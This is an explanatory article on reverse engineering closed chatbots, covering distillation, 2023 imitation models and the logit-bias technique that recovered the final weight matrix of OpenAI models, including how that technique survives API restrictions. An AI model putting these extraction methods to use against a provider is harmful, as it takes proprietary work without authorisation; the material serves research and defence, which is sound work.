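# Can AI models like ChatGPT be reverse engineered to build competing models?

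## What would it mean to reverse engineer a chatbot?

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a product works by studying it, without help from its maker. For a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the product is a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights secret. Such models are called closed, unlike open-weight models, which anyone can download.

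Reverse engineering a closed model is different from stealing it. Camilla Hrdy, a Rutgers law professor who writes on trade secrets and AI, contrasts buying a product on the open market and taking it apart, which the law has traditionally allowed, with acquiring a secret by improper means such as hacking into a computer. An intruder who copies the weight files from a company's servers, or an employee who leaves with them, has a perfect copy of the model but hasn't reverse engineered it. Such theft is a computer security problem and falls outside the subject here, which is how much an outsider can learn from a chatbot's answers.

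### From text to token

Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the language model represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists go through a stack of layers, where the model multiplies them by weights and mixes in information from the other tokens. The model's depth is the number of layers, and its hidden dimension is the length of each list. By a model's architecture, engineers mostly mean these two numbers and the way the layers connect.

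After the last layer, one list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, stands for everything the model has computed about what should come next. A final matrix of weights, the output projection matrix $\mathbf{W}$, converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$$

The scores are called logits, and there are far more of them than there are numbers in $\mathbf{h}$. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives hidden dimensions of 4,096 to 8,192 for Meta's LLaMA models, against a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The paper uses this mismatch to recover the final matrix of two older OpenAI models, but none of the layers before it.

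A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In the form that Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, set out, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 2 they flatten to about 51%, 31% and 19%. The software draws one token at random according to these odds, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next token, until the answer is complete. Some providers also report the logarithm of a token's probability, its log probability, which for the first token at temperature 1 is about −0.41.

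Because a chatbot draws each token at random, two runs of the same model can produce different text. An identical copy is therefore one that assigns the same probability as the original to every possible next token.

### What the customer sees and what the provider keeps

Most developers reach a closed model through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns an answer. The system behind it includes much more than a file of weights. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a hosted model into five layers. The lowest layer contains the training data, the base model produced by the first and largest round of training, and the post-training that turns the base model into an assistant. The second is the serving software, which schedules requests from many customers on shared chips. The third is the API, which identifies callers, enforces limits and bills for use.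 The fourth assembles the prompt, including the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's message. The fifth consists of the answers and what people or programs do with them.

An outside caller can observe only what passes through the API. Zhou and colleagues list tokens, log probabilities, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and latency (how long the answer takes). Developers who call the API write their own system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation, but users of a finished product like ChatGPT normally do not see the one its maker wrote.

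Providers disclose little about the rest, and they openly acknowledge this. Carlini and colleagues quote OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which the company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing both competition and safety. For a more recent model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price, a context window of 1,050,000 tokens (the most text the model can handle at once), a maximum output of 128,000 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. Customers need those figures to use the service, but the figures don't reveal how many layers or weights the model has.

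The API also reveals less than it used to. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its API, still describes a temperature setting between 0 and 2 and an option to receive log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these options whenever the model's reasoning is switched on, and in GPT-6 Astra it cannot be switched off. According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers now disclose at most one score per step, that of the token the model produced.

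OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model generates before it answers, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. It offers customers a summary but charges for every token of the full trace. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer never sees about 86% of the output they are billed for. Anthropic likewise returns either a summary of Claude's reasoning or no reasoning text, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that customers can send back in later requests.

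### Four degrees of copying

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks a copier's possible aims by how precisely the copy must match the original. The paper focuses on image classifiers, but the ranking also applies to chatbots. It is useful to add knowledge of the design as a separate aim.

The most demanding aim is to recover the model's exact weights. With these and enough chips, a competitor could run the same model, retrain it for other purposes and skip the cost of developing it. Questions and answers alone cannot reveal which weights the provider uses, because many different sets of weights behave identically. For example, one common type of neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If it multiplies its input by 2 and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, a positive input comes out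 six times larger. Multiplying by 4 and then by 1.5 gives the same result for every input. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged.

A copier might therefore settle for different weights that compute the same function, meaning they give the same output as the original for every possible input. Commercially, this would be as good as having the exact weights, because the rival would have the same product and could study its internals and train it further. Jagielski and colleagues managed this for small two-layer networks, but they also proved that it can be infeasible in the worst case. They constructed networks whose output is zero except on a tiny patch of inputs, which the copier has to find by trial. If each of $k$ input features can take $p$ values, the search takes on the order of $p^k$ queries. With 256 possible values, as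 in an ordinary digital image, and $k = 10$, that is about $10^{24}$ queries. Real models aren't designed this way, so the theorem doesn't rule out copying any particular one, but it does mean that a general method has to assume something about its target.

A far less demanding goal is a copy that performs about as well on the tasks that matter, even if its architecture, size and weights are different. On a simple task, this can take few queries to the original model. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained an original model on 73,257 labelled photographs of house-number digits, and it reached 97.36% accuracy. Their simulated copier had the same photographs without the labels, used the original to label only 250 of them, and trained a model that reached 95.82%. Sorting digits into ten classes is much simpler than holding a conversation. More recently, *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin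 and colleagues, 2026) copied a single ability of language models, grading the quality of text, using only the visible answers of its targets, which included the closed models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The copies reached up to 87% accuracy at picking the better of two texts.

Last, a competitor might learn only the model's design (its depth, hidden dimension and total number of weights). The competitor would still have to find data and pay for training, but the design can save money. Jagielski and colleagues note that the search for a good architecture and training settings often costs more than the final training run. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes stolen designs as a means for rivals to reconstruct or optimise models of their own. A stolen design is probably worth less than it was, since nearly all commercial chatbots now share one broad design,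 the transformer. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this convergence as a reason why copying has become easier. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites earlier work in which researchers copied a model's behaviour without knowing its design, though knowing it brought the copy closer to the original.

A rival product only needs to behave similarly, because customers pay for answers and can't inspect the weights behind them. A law firm choosing between two chatbots will compare the quality of the drafts, the speed and the price, and a model with half as many layers may well be faster and cheaper. American security agencies also focused on abilities when they warned about copying in September 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026),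 competing developers could gain reasoning, coding and agentic abilities without bearing the full cost of developing them.

### Accuracy and fidelity

"Similar behaviour" can mean two things, which researchers measure separately. Accuracy is the share of questions the copy gets right. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. Jagielski and colleagues write $O$ for the original, $\hat{O}$ for the copy, $x$ for a question and $y$ for the true answer. Accuracy is then the probability that $\hat{O}(x)$ picks $y$, and fidelity, in their experiments, is the probability that $\hat{O}(x)$ and $O(x)$ pick the same answer.

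In a hypothetical ten-question test, the original model gets the first eight questions right and the last two wrong. Copy A gives the same answer as the original to every question. Copy B gets the first two wrong but the other eight right, including the two the original got wrong.

| | Questions 1–2 | Questions 3–8 | Questions 9–10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right | right | wrong | 80% | – |
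| Copy A | right | right | wrong, same answers as the original | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | wrong | right | right | 80% | 60% |

The two copies would tie on a leaderboard. Which is better depends on what the copier wants. Someone looking for inputs that trick the original would prefer Copy A, because an attack developed on a faithful copy is more likely to work on the original. A business doesn't need the original's errors, so Copy B would serve it just as well. Jagielski and colleagues rank matching the original's accuracy as the easiest goal because the copy doesn't have to reproduce the mistakes.

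High fidelity is also hard to reach by training on answers. In a test on small pictures of clothing, the same team gave a simulated copier every advantage, including the original's exact training setup and random starting point. Agreement with the original peaked at 93.7% on ordinary test pictures, and was only 65.7% on images of random noise. The remaining differences came from tiny irregularities in how the graphics chips did arithmetic. A copy can therefore do well on the usual tasks but still differ from the original on unusual inputs, which is a serious flaw in a replica but often tolerable in a competing product.

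### Parameter extraction and distillation

Each of these goals has its own technique. Parameter extraction uses a model's answers to queries to solve for its actual weights, or equivalent ones. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student learns to imitate the teacher's behaviour but has its own weights.

Distillation is an everyday tool as well as a way to copy a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes it in the issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as a cheap way to move skills from a large, expensive model into a small one. The brief distinguishes authorised from adversarial use. A company distilling its own model can train the small model on the large model's full list of probabilities for each next token, whereas an outsider usually has only the text.

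Published sources often call both techniques "model extraction". In February 2026, Google's threat analysts used "model extraction attacks" and "distillation attacks" interchangeably, as PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models* reported. Sun and colleagues distinguish copying a model's behaviour from recovering its weights or architecture, but call both "model extraction". Hrdy reserves the term for aggressive attempts to get at a model's architecture and parameters, while granting that the line between these and distillation is fine. A report that somebody has "extracted" a chatbot may therefore mean that they computed part of its weights, or only that they saved many of its answers and trained another model on them.

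## Why did experts think it could not be done?

In 2023 Camilla Hrdy asked a panel at a trade secret conference at Georgetown whether ChatGPT could be reverse engineered. Several panellists laughed. AI experts also told her "it's not going to happen," Hrdy (2025) recalls in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*. But one of her students, Devin Owens, who had a background in patent law and computer science, insisted that a copier could send a model huge numbers of queries and train an imitation on the responses. Owens later wrote a student note arguing that AI models are so vulnerable to this kind of copying that nobody can really own them.

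Security researchers had doubts too. In 2024, when Carlini and colleagues announced that they had recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, they wrote that "most people (including us)" had dismissed model extraction as impractical. They had assumed that distilling a model would cost at least as much as training a new one, and that nobody could recover the weights almost bit for bit. Some specialists were more worried. RAND, an American research institute, asked security experts about extraction for a report on protecting model weights, and their answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

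### Why lawyers asked

A trade secret is information that has value because others don't know it and can't readily work it out, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unlike a patent, it doesn't protect against a rival who discovers the same thing honestly. The U.S. Code (2021) expressly excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of getting a secret. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a law review article, calls this protection fragile for that reason.

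AI companies still rely on secrecy, which often suits them better than patents, according to Hrdy's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025). Secrecy is easy to maintain, while a patent application can become public after 18 months. Examiners may also reject AI inventions as abstract ideas, and patent holders would struggle to detect competitors using their inventions.

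Software companies sell programs in compiled form, which is hard to turn back into readable source code, and courts have let them claim the source code as a secret even after selling millions of copies. If nobody can work back from ChatGPT's answers to the model's weights, OpenAI is in a similar position and can keep the weights secret for as long as it likes. If working them out is quick and cheap, the weights may not qualify as a secret at all. If it is possible but slow or expensive, the secret is valid, but a rival who works out the weights by fair means may use them.

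Even if a model can be reverse engineered, a court could still object to the method. Hrdy notes in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that some courts have treated automated scraping as an improper means, especially where a website's terms forbade it.

### Too many weights

Researchers had been copying small models for years. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts as targets. The services returned a precise probability with each prediction, and the team used these probabilities as equations. In logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, the probability of "yes" is

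$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $d$ input values, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each of them and $\beta$ is a constant. That leaves $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to find them. Take a model with a single input. If it returns a probability of about 0.27 for $x=0$, the right-hand formula gives $\beta=-1$. If it returns about 0.73 for $x=1$, then $w+\beta=1$ and $w=2$, and the copier has the whole model after two queries.

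Researchers copied a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits in 70 seconds, using 650 queries, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. Neural networks took more work, because their equations can't be solved directly and a computer has to approach a solution step by step. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test cases. With five times as many queries, agreement rose to 99.96%.

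These results did not much worry the makers of large language models. At five queries per parameter, copying a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take 875 billion queries. According to Carlini and colleagues, the later attacks on neural networks worked only on fairly small models, and the attacker had to be able to enter any number as input and read the output at very high precision. A chatbot accepts only tokens, so an attacker cannot change its input by a millionth and measure the effect.

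Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, considers an information-based version of this argument the strongest case against extraction. He described the argument in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, saying that nobody can infer 10 trillion bits of weights from a billion bits of output. Some of the experts he had spoken to thought this made extraction mathematically impossible.

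Nevo himself was not convinced by this argument, because it assumes that the copier needs every bit. Models still work reasonably well when engineers store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. He also suggested copying only one-eighth of a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each input to a few of its many parts. Together, these steps would reduce 10 trillion bits to about 310 billion. He estimated that ChatGPT was producing at least 100 billion bits a day, so a copier who secretly accounted for a tenth of its traffic could collect enough in a couple of months.

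His calculation favors the copier. The experts in such a model are usually pieces of each layer, and one set of pieces may be of little use without the others. The calculation also counts every bit of text as if it revealed something new about the weights. Even with enough information, a copier would still need a method to solve for the weights. Nevo did not claim that anyone had one, only that people shouldn't be confident that none exists. He compared neural networks to the scrambling function that once protected the secret keys in mobile phone SIM cards. Cryptographers designed such functions to resist this kind of attack, but researchers still learned to extract the key, at first with tens of thousands of queries and eventually with eight. Nobody designed neural networks to hide their weights. But Nevo conceded that a SIM key is tiny compared with a language model.

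### Too little in the answers

The early attacks also relied on unusually detailed outputs, including probabilities. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the probabilities and kept only the predicted category, some of their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. A chatbot that returns only text reveals even less about its calculations. This objection assumed that providers would return only text, but in 2023 OpenAI's API returned more, which allowed Carlini and colleagues to extract the last layer.

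The argument also assumed that the copier wanted the weights. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tried to copy only a model's behaviour. They simulated companies that took BERT, a language model Google had released to the public, trained it further for a single task, and sold access to it. The copier also downloaded BERT, sent sentences from Wikipedia or even random strings of words to the company's model, and trained its own BERT on the replies.

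A copy of a model that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative cost an estimated $62 in fees and reached 91.4% accuracy, against 93.1% for the original. A copy made using only the original's verdicts, without probabilities, still reached 91.3%. A copy of a question-answering model cost about $115 and scored 86.1 out of 100, against 90.6 for the original. Limited outputs hardly hindered imitation, although they were a serious obstacle to solving for a model's weights.

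Even so, these tasks were much narrower than those of a chatbot that can discuss anything. The copies were also inexact. On artificial questions like those it had trained on, the question-answering copy's agreement with the original was only 59.2 out of 100. The copier had also started from the same public base model as the original, whereas OpenAI's base models were private.

### The know-how is not in the answers

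Another objection is that a chatbot is hard to build because of the work that goes into it, and its answers don't show this work. Hrdy lists algorithms, code, training data and details of training and fine-tuning among the things a company might protect as trade secrets. A customer can ask ChatGPT a million questions without seeing the text OpenAI collected or the training runs that failed.

Krishna and colleagues had some evidence for this view. They repeated the question-answering attack with a small model that had not first learned language from a large body of text, and its score fell to 58.9 at best. The same model scored 79.6 when trained on real questions with correct answers, so its size alone doesn't explain the failure. The copier needed a model that had already learned the language, but it didn't have to be the same model the victim used. A copy built on XLNet, a stronger public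 model than BERT, scored 89.2, higher than the copy built on BERT.

The objection therefore depended on the quality of the models a copier could download. As long as the best public models were far behind OpenAI's, a rival would have to repeat most of the expensive work, and copying would save little. Early in 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models good enough for researchers to try imitating ChatGPT with them.

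### The imitation models of 2023

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* at Stanford by training the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. They started with 175 examples written by people and had the OpenAI model produce more like them, as TechTalks describes. The answers cost about $500, and the whole project cost less than $600. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model, which was 25 times larger, won 89 times.

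A second copy, Vicuna, was trained on 70,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing ChatGPT chats. Its developers had GPT-4 grade both models' answers, and it rated Vicuna's equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of questions. They advertised Vicuna as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

It looked as if anyone with a few hundred dollars could build their own ChatGPT. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, saw Alpaca's low price as a threat to companies like OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*. The article also said that Alpaca made up facts more often than the OpenAI model it imitated.

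In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the idea by training models on ChatGPT's answers. They collected the answers from ShareGPT, from a research dataset and from public Discord channels. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, and the researchers wrote that this quality surprised them.

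Then they ran standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall, programming and school mathematics. On these, the copies did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes worse. More imitation data didn't help. Training on answers chosen for one task worked much better, as these results for the 13-billion-parameter model show:

| Model | Factual questions (% correct) | News summaries (score) |
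|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, no imitation | 20 | 27.3 |
| Trained on general ChatGPT conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| Trained on ChatGPT answers for the task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Targeted training on only about 6,000 examples of factual questions narrowed the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT by 7 points. Training on the far larger collection of general conversations made the model worse.

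The raters had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untrained LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time and the copy 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The copies also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone. When asked how two methods of training AI systems differ, the copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but nearly everything in its answer was wrong. Raters who weren't experts had little chance of noticing. The team had left programming questions out of the human comparison because ordinary raters couldn't judge them reliably, so the raters never saw one of the copies' main weaknesses. GPT-4 was not much better as a judge, and its ratings followed the same pattern.

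A better base model did help. Scores rose steadily from the smallest model to the largest, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers without access to ChatGPT's internals should build stronger base models instead of collecting more of its answers. They believed that a model gains most of its knowledge in the first, largest round of training, and that a little further training mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. The imitation data was perhaps a thousandth of the amount used in that first round. They thought that companies with a large lead in base models were fairly safe from imitators, while those that had only added private training data to a public model were more exposed.

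### How much of that result depended on 2023

The finding about style doesn't depend much on which models the team used, because people still find it hard to check a fluent answer on a subject they don't know. The pessimism about copying ability is less general, because it came from pairing weak base models with a much stronger teacher. No public model at the time was close to ChatGPT, and the largest in the experiment had 13 billion parameters. Gudibande and colleagues wrote that if two groups had equally good base models, one could easily mimic the other's persona and behaviour. They recommended improving the base model, which might also allow imitation to start working.

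The results also depended on the kind of answers the copies learned from. These came from everyday chats, where ChatGPT usually gave a fairly short reply without showing any working. A student that sees only the answer to a hard mathematics problem learns little about how to solve the next one, so we can't tell from the flat scores in mathematics and programming how well a student would do if it saw the teacher's full working. Later developers trained students on long reasoning traces and passed on much more of the teacher's problem-solving ability. This doesn't extend to factual recall, because step-by-step reasoning can't supply a date or a name that the student never learned.

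Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged other gaps in their study. They trained the copies only to reproduce ChatGPT's answers and did not have ChatGPT grade the copies' own attempts, which might have taught the copies more. They also used whatever conversations were available instead of choosing questions that targeted what the copies got wrong.

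## Can a model's weights be recovered from its answers?

An outsider can recover a small part of a model's weights if the provider reveals enough about the scores the model gives to possible next words. In March 2024, two teams independently published almost the same method for recovering a language model's last layer through an API. Cryptographers have also learned to recover every weight of some small networks, and in December 2026 one team did so for a complete transformer block with about a million parameters. All of these attacks need more detailed answers than a chatbot gives its users, and no known method recovers weights from ordinary text.

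### Why the last layer is exposed

In the formula $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$, the last matrix $\mathbf{W}$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, but the list $\mathbf{h}$ has only $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the hidden dimension. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 logits from a few thousand numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

Take a toy model with five tokens and $d = 2$, whose last matrix is

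$$\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\\ 2 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that three prompts lead to these hidden lists and logits:

| Prompt | Hidden list $\mathbf{h}$ | Logits $\mathbf{z}$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0, 1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5, −2) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5, −3) |

The logits for C equal those for B minus those for A. Any other prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because every pair of numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). A copier who sees only the right-hand column can therefore keep collecting logits until each new list is a mixture of the earlier ones. The number of lists collected before that point is the hidden dimension, here 2.

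Mathematicians call this number the rank of the table of logits. In a real model, rounding errors prevent any list from being an exact mixture of the others, so both teams used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits a table into independent patterns and gives each one a size, called its singular value. With perfect arithmetic, exactly $d$ singular values would be above zero. In practice, the first $d$ are large and the rest are tiny, so the copier estimates $d$ by finding where the values drop most sharply.

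Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open-weight models, where they could check the result. Pythia-1.4B has a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every prompt added a new pattern, so the dimension could not be determined. With slightly more, the number of large singular values stopped growing at 2,047, one short because of how the model normalises its numbers. For five of the six models they tested, the estimate was within one of the true dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which the estimate was 757. The team found that this model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

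The same table also contains the weights, in a slightly scrambled form. Writing the toy model's logits for A and B side by side gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3\\ 2 & 1\\ 3 & 4\\ 0 & 5\\ 1 & -2\end{pmatrix} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{G}, \qquad \mathbf{G} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $\mathbf{G}$ are the hidden lists for A and B. The copier never sees them, so it has the last matrix multiplied by an unknown $2 \times 2$ matrix. This multiplication preserves relations between tokens, so the third row is the sum of the first two in both versions. For a real model, the singular value decomposition serves the same purpose, using thousands of noisy lists, and gives a more precise result.

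More queries would not reveal $\mathbf{G}$. A model that used $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G}$ as its last matrix and $\mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{h}$ as its hidden list would produce the same logits, since $(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G})(\mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can find the exact $\mathbf{W}$ of a standard transformer from its logits. In theory a copier could work out about half of the $d^2$ unknown numbers in $\mathbf{G}$, but the team had no efficient way to do this. $\mathbf{G}$ is fairly small compared with $\mathbf{W}$. If $\mathbf{W}$ has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, as in Meta's smallest LLaMA model, it has 131 million entries and $\mathbf{G}$ has 17 million.

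### Getting logits out of an API

In 2023, OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens but did not return logits. It also had a setting called logit bias that let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers used it to block unwanted words or keep an answer within a fixed format.

Together, the two features let a copier read the whole list. The copier picks the most likely token, $R$, as a reference and adds a large bias $B$ to four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five. For each boosted token $i$, the API then returns log probabilities that satisfy

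$$\log p_i - \log p_R = z_i + B - z_R$$

Suppose the bias is 10 and the boosted token's log-probability is 6 above the reference token's. Without the boost it would have been 4 below, so $z_i - z_R = -4$. Each query gives four such differences, so reading every logit for one prompt takes about 25,000 queries if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. To find only the hidden dimension $d$, the copier needs slightly more than $d$ logits per prompt.

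This sounds like a lot of queries, but each was only a few tokens long and cost almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues attacked five models with OpenAI's permission:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
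| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the team to keep the two for GPT-3.5 secret. The team recovered the full matrices of ada and babbage for under $20 in total. Once aligned with the real weights, the copies had typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, respectively, compared with about 0.02 for a matrix of random numbers in the tests on open-weight models. The team did not extract the GPT-3.5 matrices, to protect the weights, and it deleted the data from the attack.

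Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had no such agreement with OpenAI and published an estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected the full probabilities for nearly 6,000 prompts for less than $1,000. OpenAI's API complicated the work by returning slightly different numbers when they repeated a query, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They told these versions apart by the gap between the two most likely tokens, which stayed the same when they boosted other tokens.

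The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, but Finlayson and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted answers would have pushed the count up. Most known transformers with that hidden dimension have around 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that GPT-3.5-turbo used about that many for each token. If it was a mixture of experts, its total could have been much higher. The estimate is plausible, but neither the hidden dimension nor the number of parameters has been publicly confirmed.

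### How much of the model this is

The last matrix contains a small share of a model's weights, and that share shrinks as models grow. It contains about 2% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter version.

The method can't simply continue to the next layer down. It works because the last step is linear, meaning that doubling $\mathbf{h}$ doubles every logit, and adding two hidden lists adds their logits. The earlier layers contain nonlinear functions, for which this isn't true. Carlini and colleagues considered whether the attack could recover the whole model and answered "probably not", at least not as a direct extension, because even one nonlinear function would break it.

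A rival would gain little from the last matrix alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences, and Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model. But two different models almost never produce logits with the same pattern of mixtures, so a customer could use the pattern as a signature to check which model a company is serving, or to notice that the company has quietly replaced it.

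Researchers have also recovered other isolated parts of language models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists prompts and the decoding algorithm, the rule for picking a token from the probabilities. But Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract precise weights from a commercial transformer.

### What providers changed

Carlini and colleagues thought of the attack in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They told the affected companies in December and waited 90 days before publishing. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted queries that combined logit bias with log probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

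The new rule made the attack more expensive but still possible. A copier who has logit bias but no log probabilities can raise a token's bias step by step until the model outputs that token. The bias at that point equals the gap between the token's logit and the top one. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, up from a quarter of a query before the rule. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that someone who already has the model's signature needs far fewer queries, because they can calculate all the logits for a new prompt from $d$ of them. For a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, this cuts the number of queries from 25,000 to about 800. One person could pay to obtain the signature and then share it with everyone.

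Removing logit bias altogether would have worked better, according to Finlayson and colleagues, who knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But customers would lose a useful feature. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a simple list of forbidden tokens. They also showed that a provider could mislead copiers by adding fake columns to the last matrix and feeding them random noise. This made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768, with almost no effect on its predictions.

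This method has since been further limited because OpenAI no longer supports log probabilities when reasoning is switched on. Outsiders can still estimate a model's width in other ways, but that is a single number and doesn't reveal any of the weights.

### Solving for every weight

Other researchers have tried to recover whole networks, starting with much smaller ones. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the task as codebreaking. A cryptanalyst feeds chosen messages into a cipher and works out the secret key from the results. They similarly fed chosen inputs into a network and worked out its weights from the outputs.

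They attacked networks built from ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. The output of such a network is made of straight pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink marks the point where a neuron switches on or off. Take a network with two inputs and a single neuron:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 + 1)$$

The copier sets $x_2$ to zero and slowly increases $x_1$. The output stays at zero until $x_1 = -0.5$, then rises by 6 for each unit. Past this kink, increasing $x_2$ by one unit lowers the output by 3. The only function of this kind that fits is $\max(0,\; 6x_1 - 3x_2 + 3)$. It gives the same output as the original for every input, though its numbers are different. A larger network has many kinks, and the change of slope at each one reveals the weights of one neuron, up to a scaling factor. Once the copier has solved a layer, they can calculate its output and start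 on the next.

The copies were about a million times more precise than those from previous attacks and took a hundredth of the queries. But exact recovery had worked only on small networks, with at most three hidden layers and trained on random data, and took too long on deeper networks trained on standard tasks, according to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues then found a method whose running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). An exponential method would soon become impractical as networks got larger.

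All of this assumed that the copier could read the network's exact numerical output. At the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a method that needs only the final label, such as "dog" or "car" (*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*). The copier can search for inputs where the label flips, because the scores of two labels are equal there.

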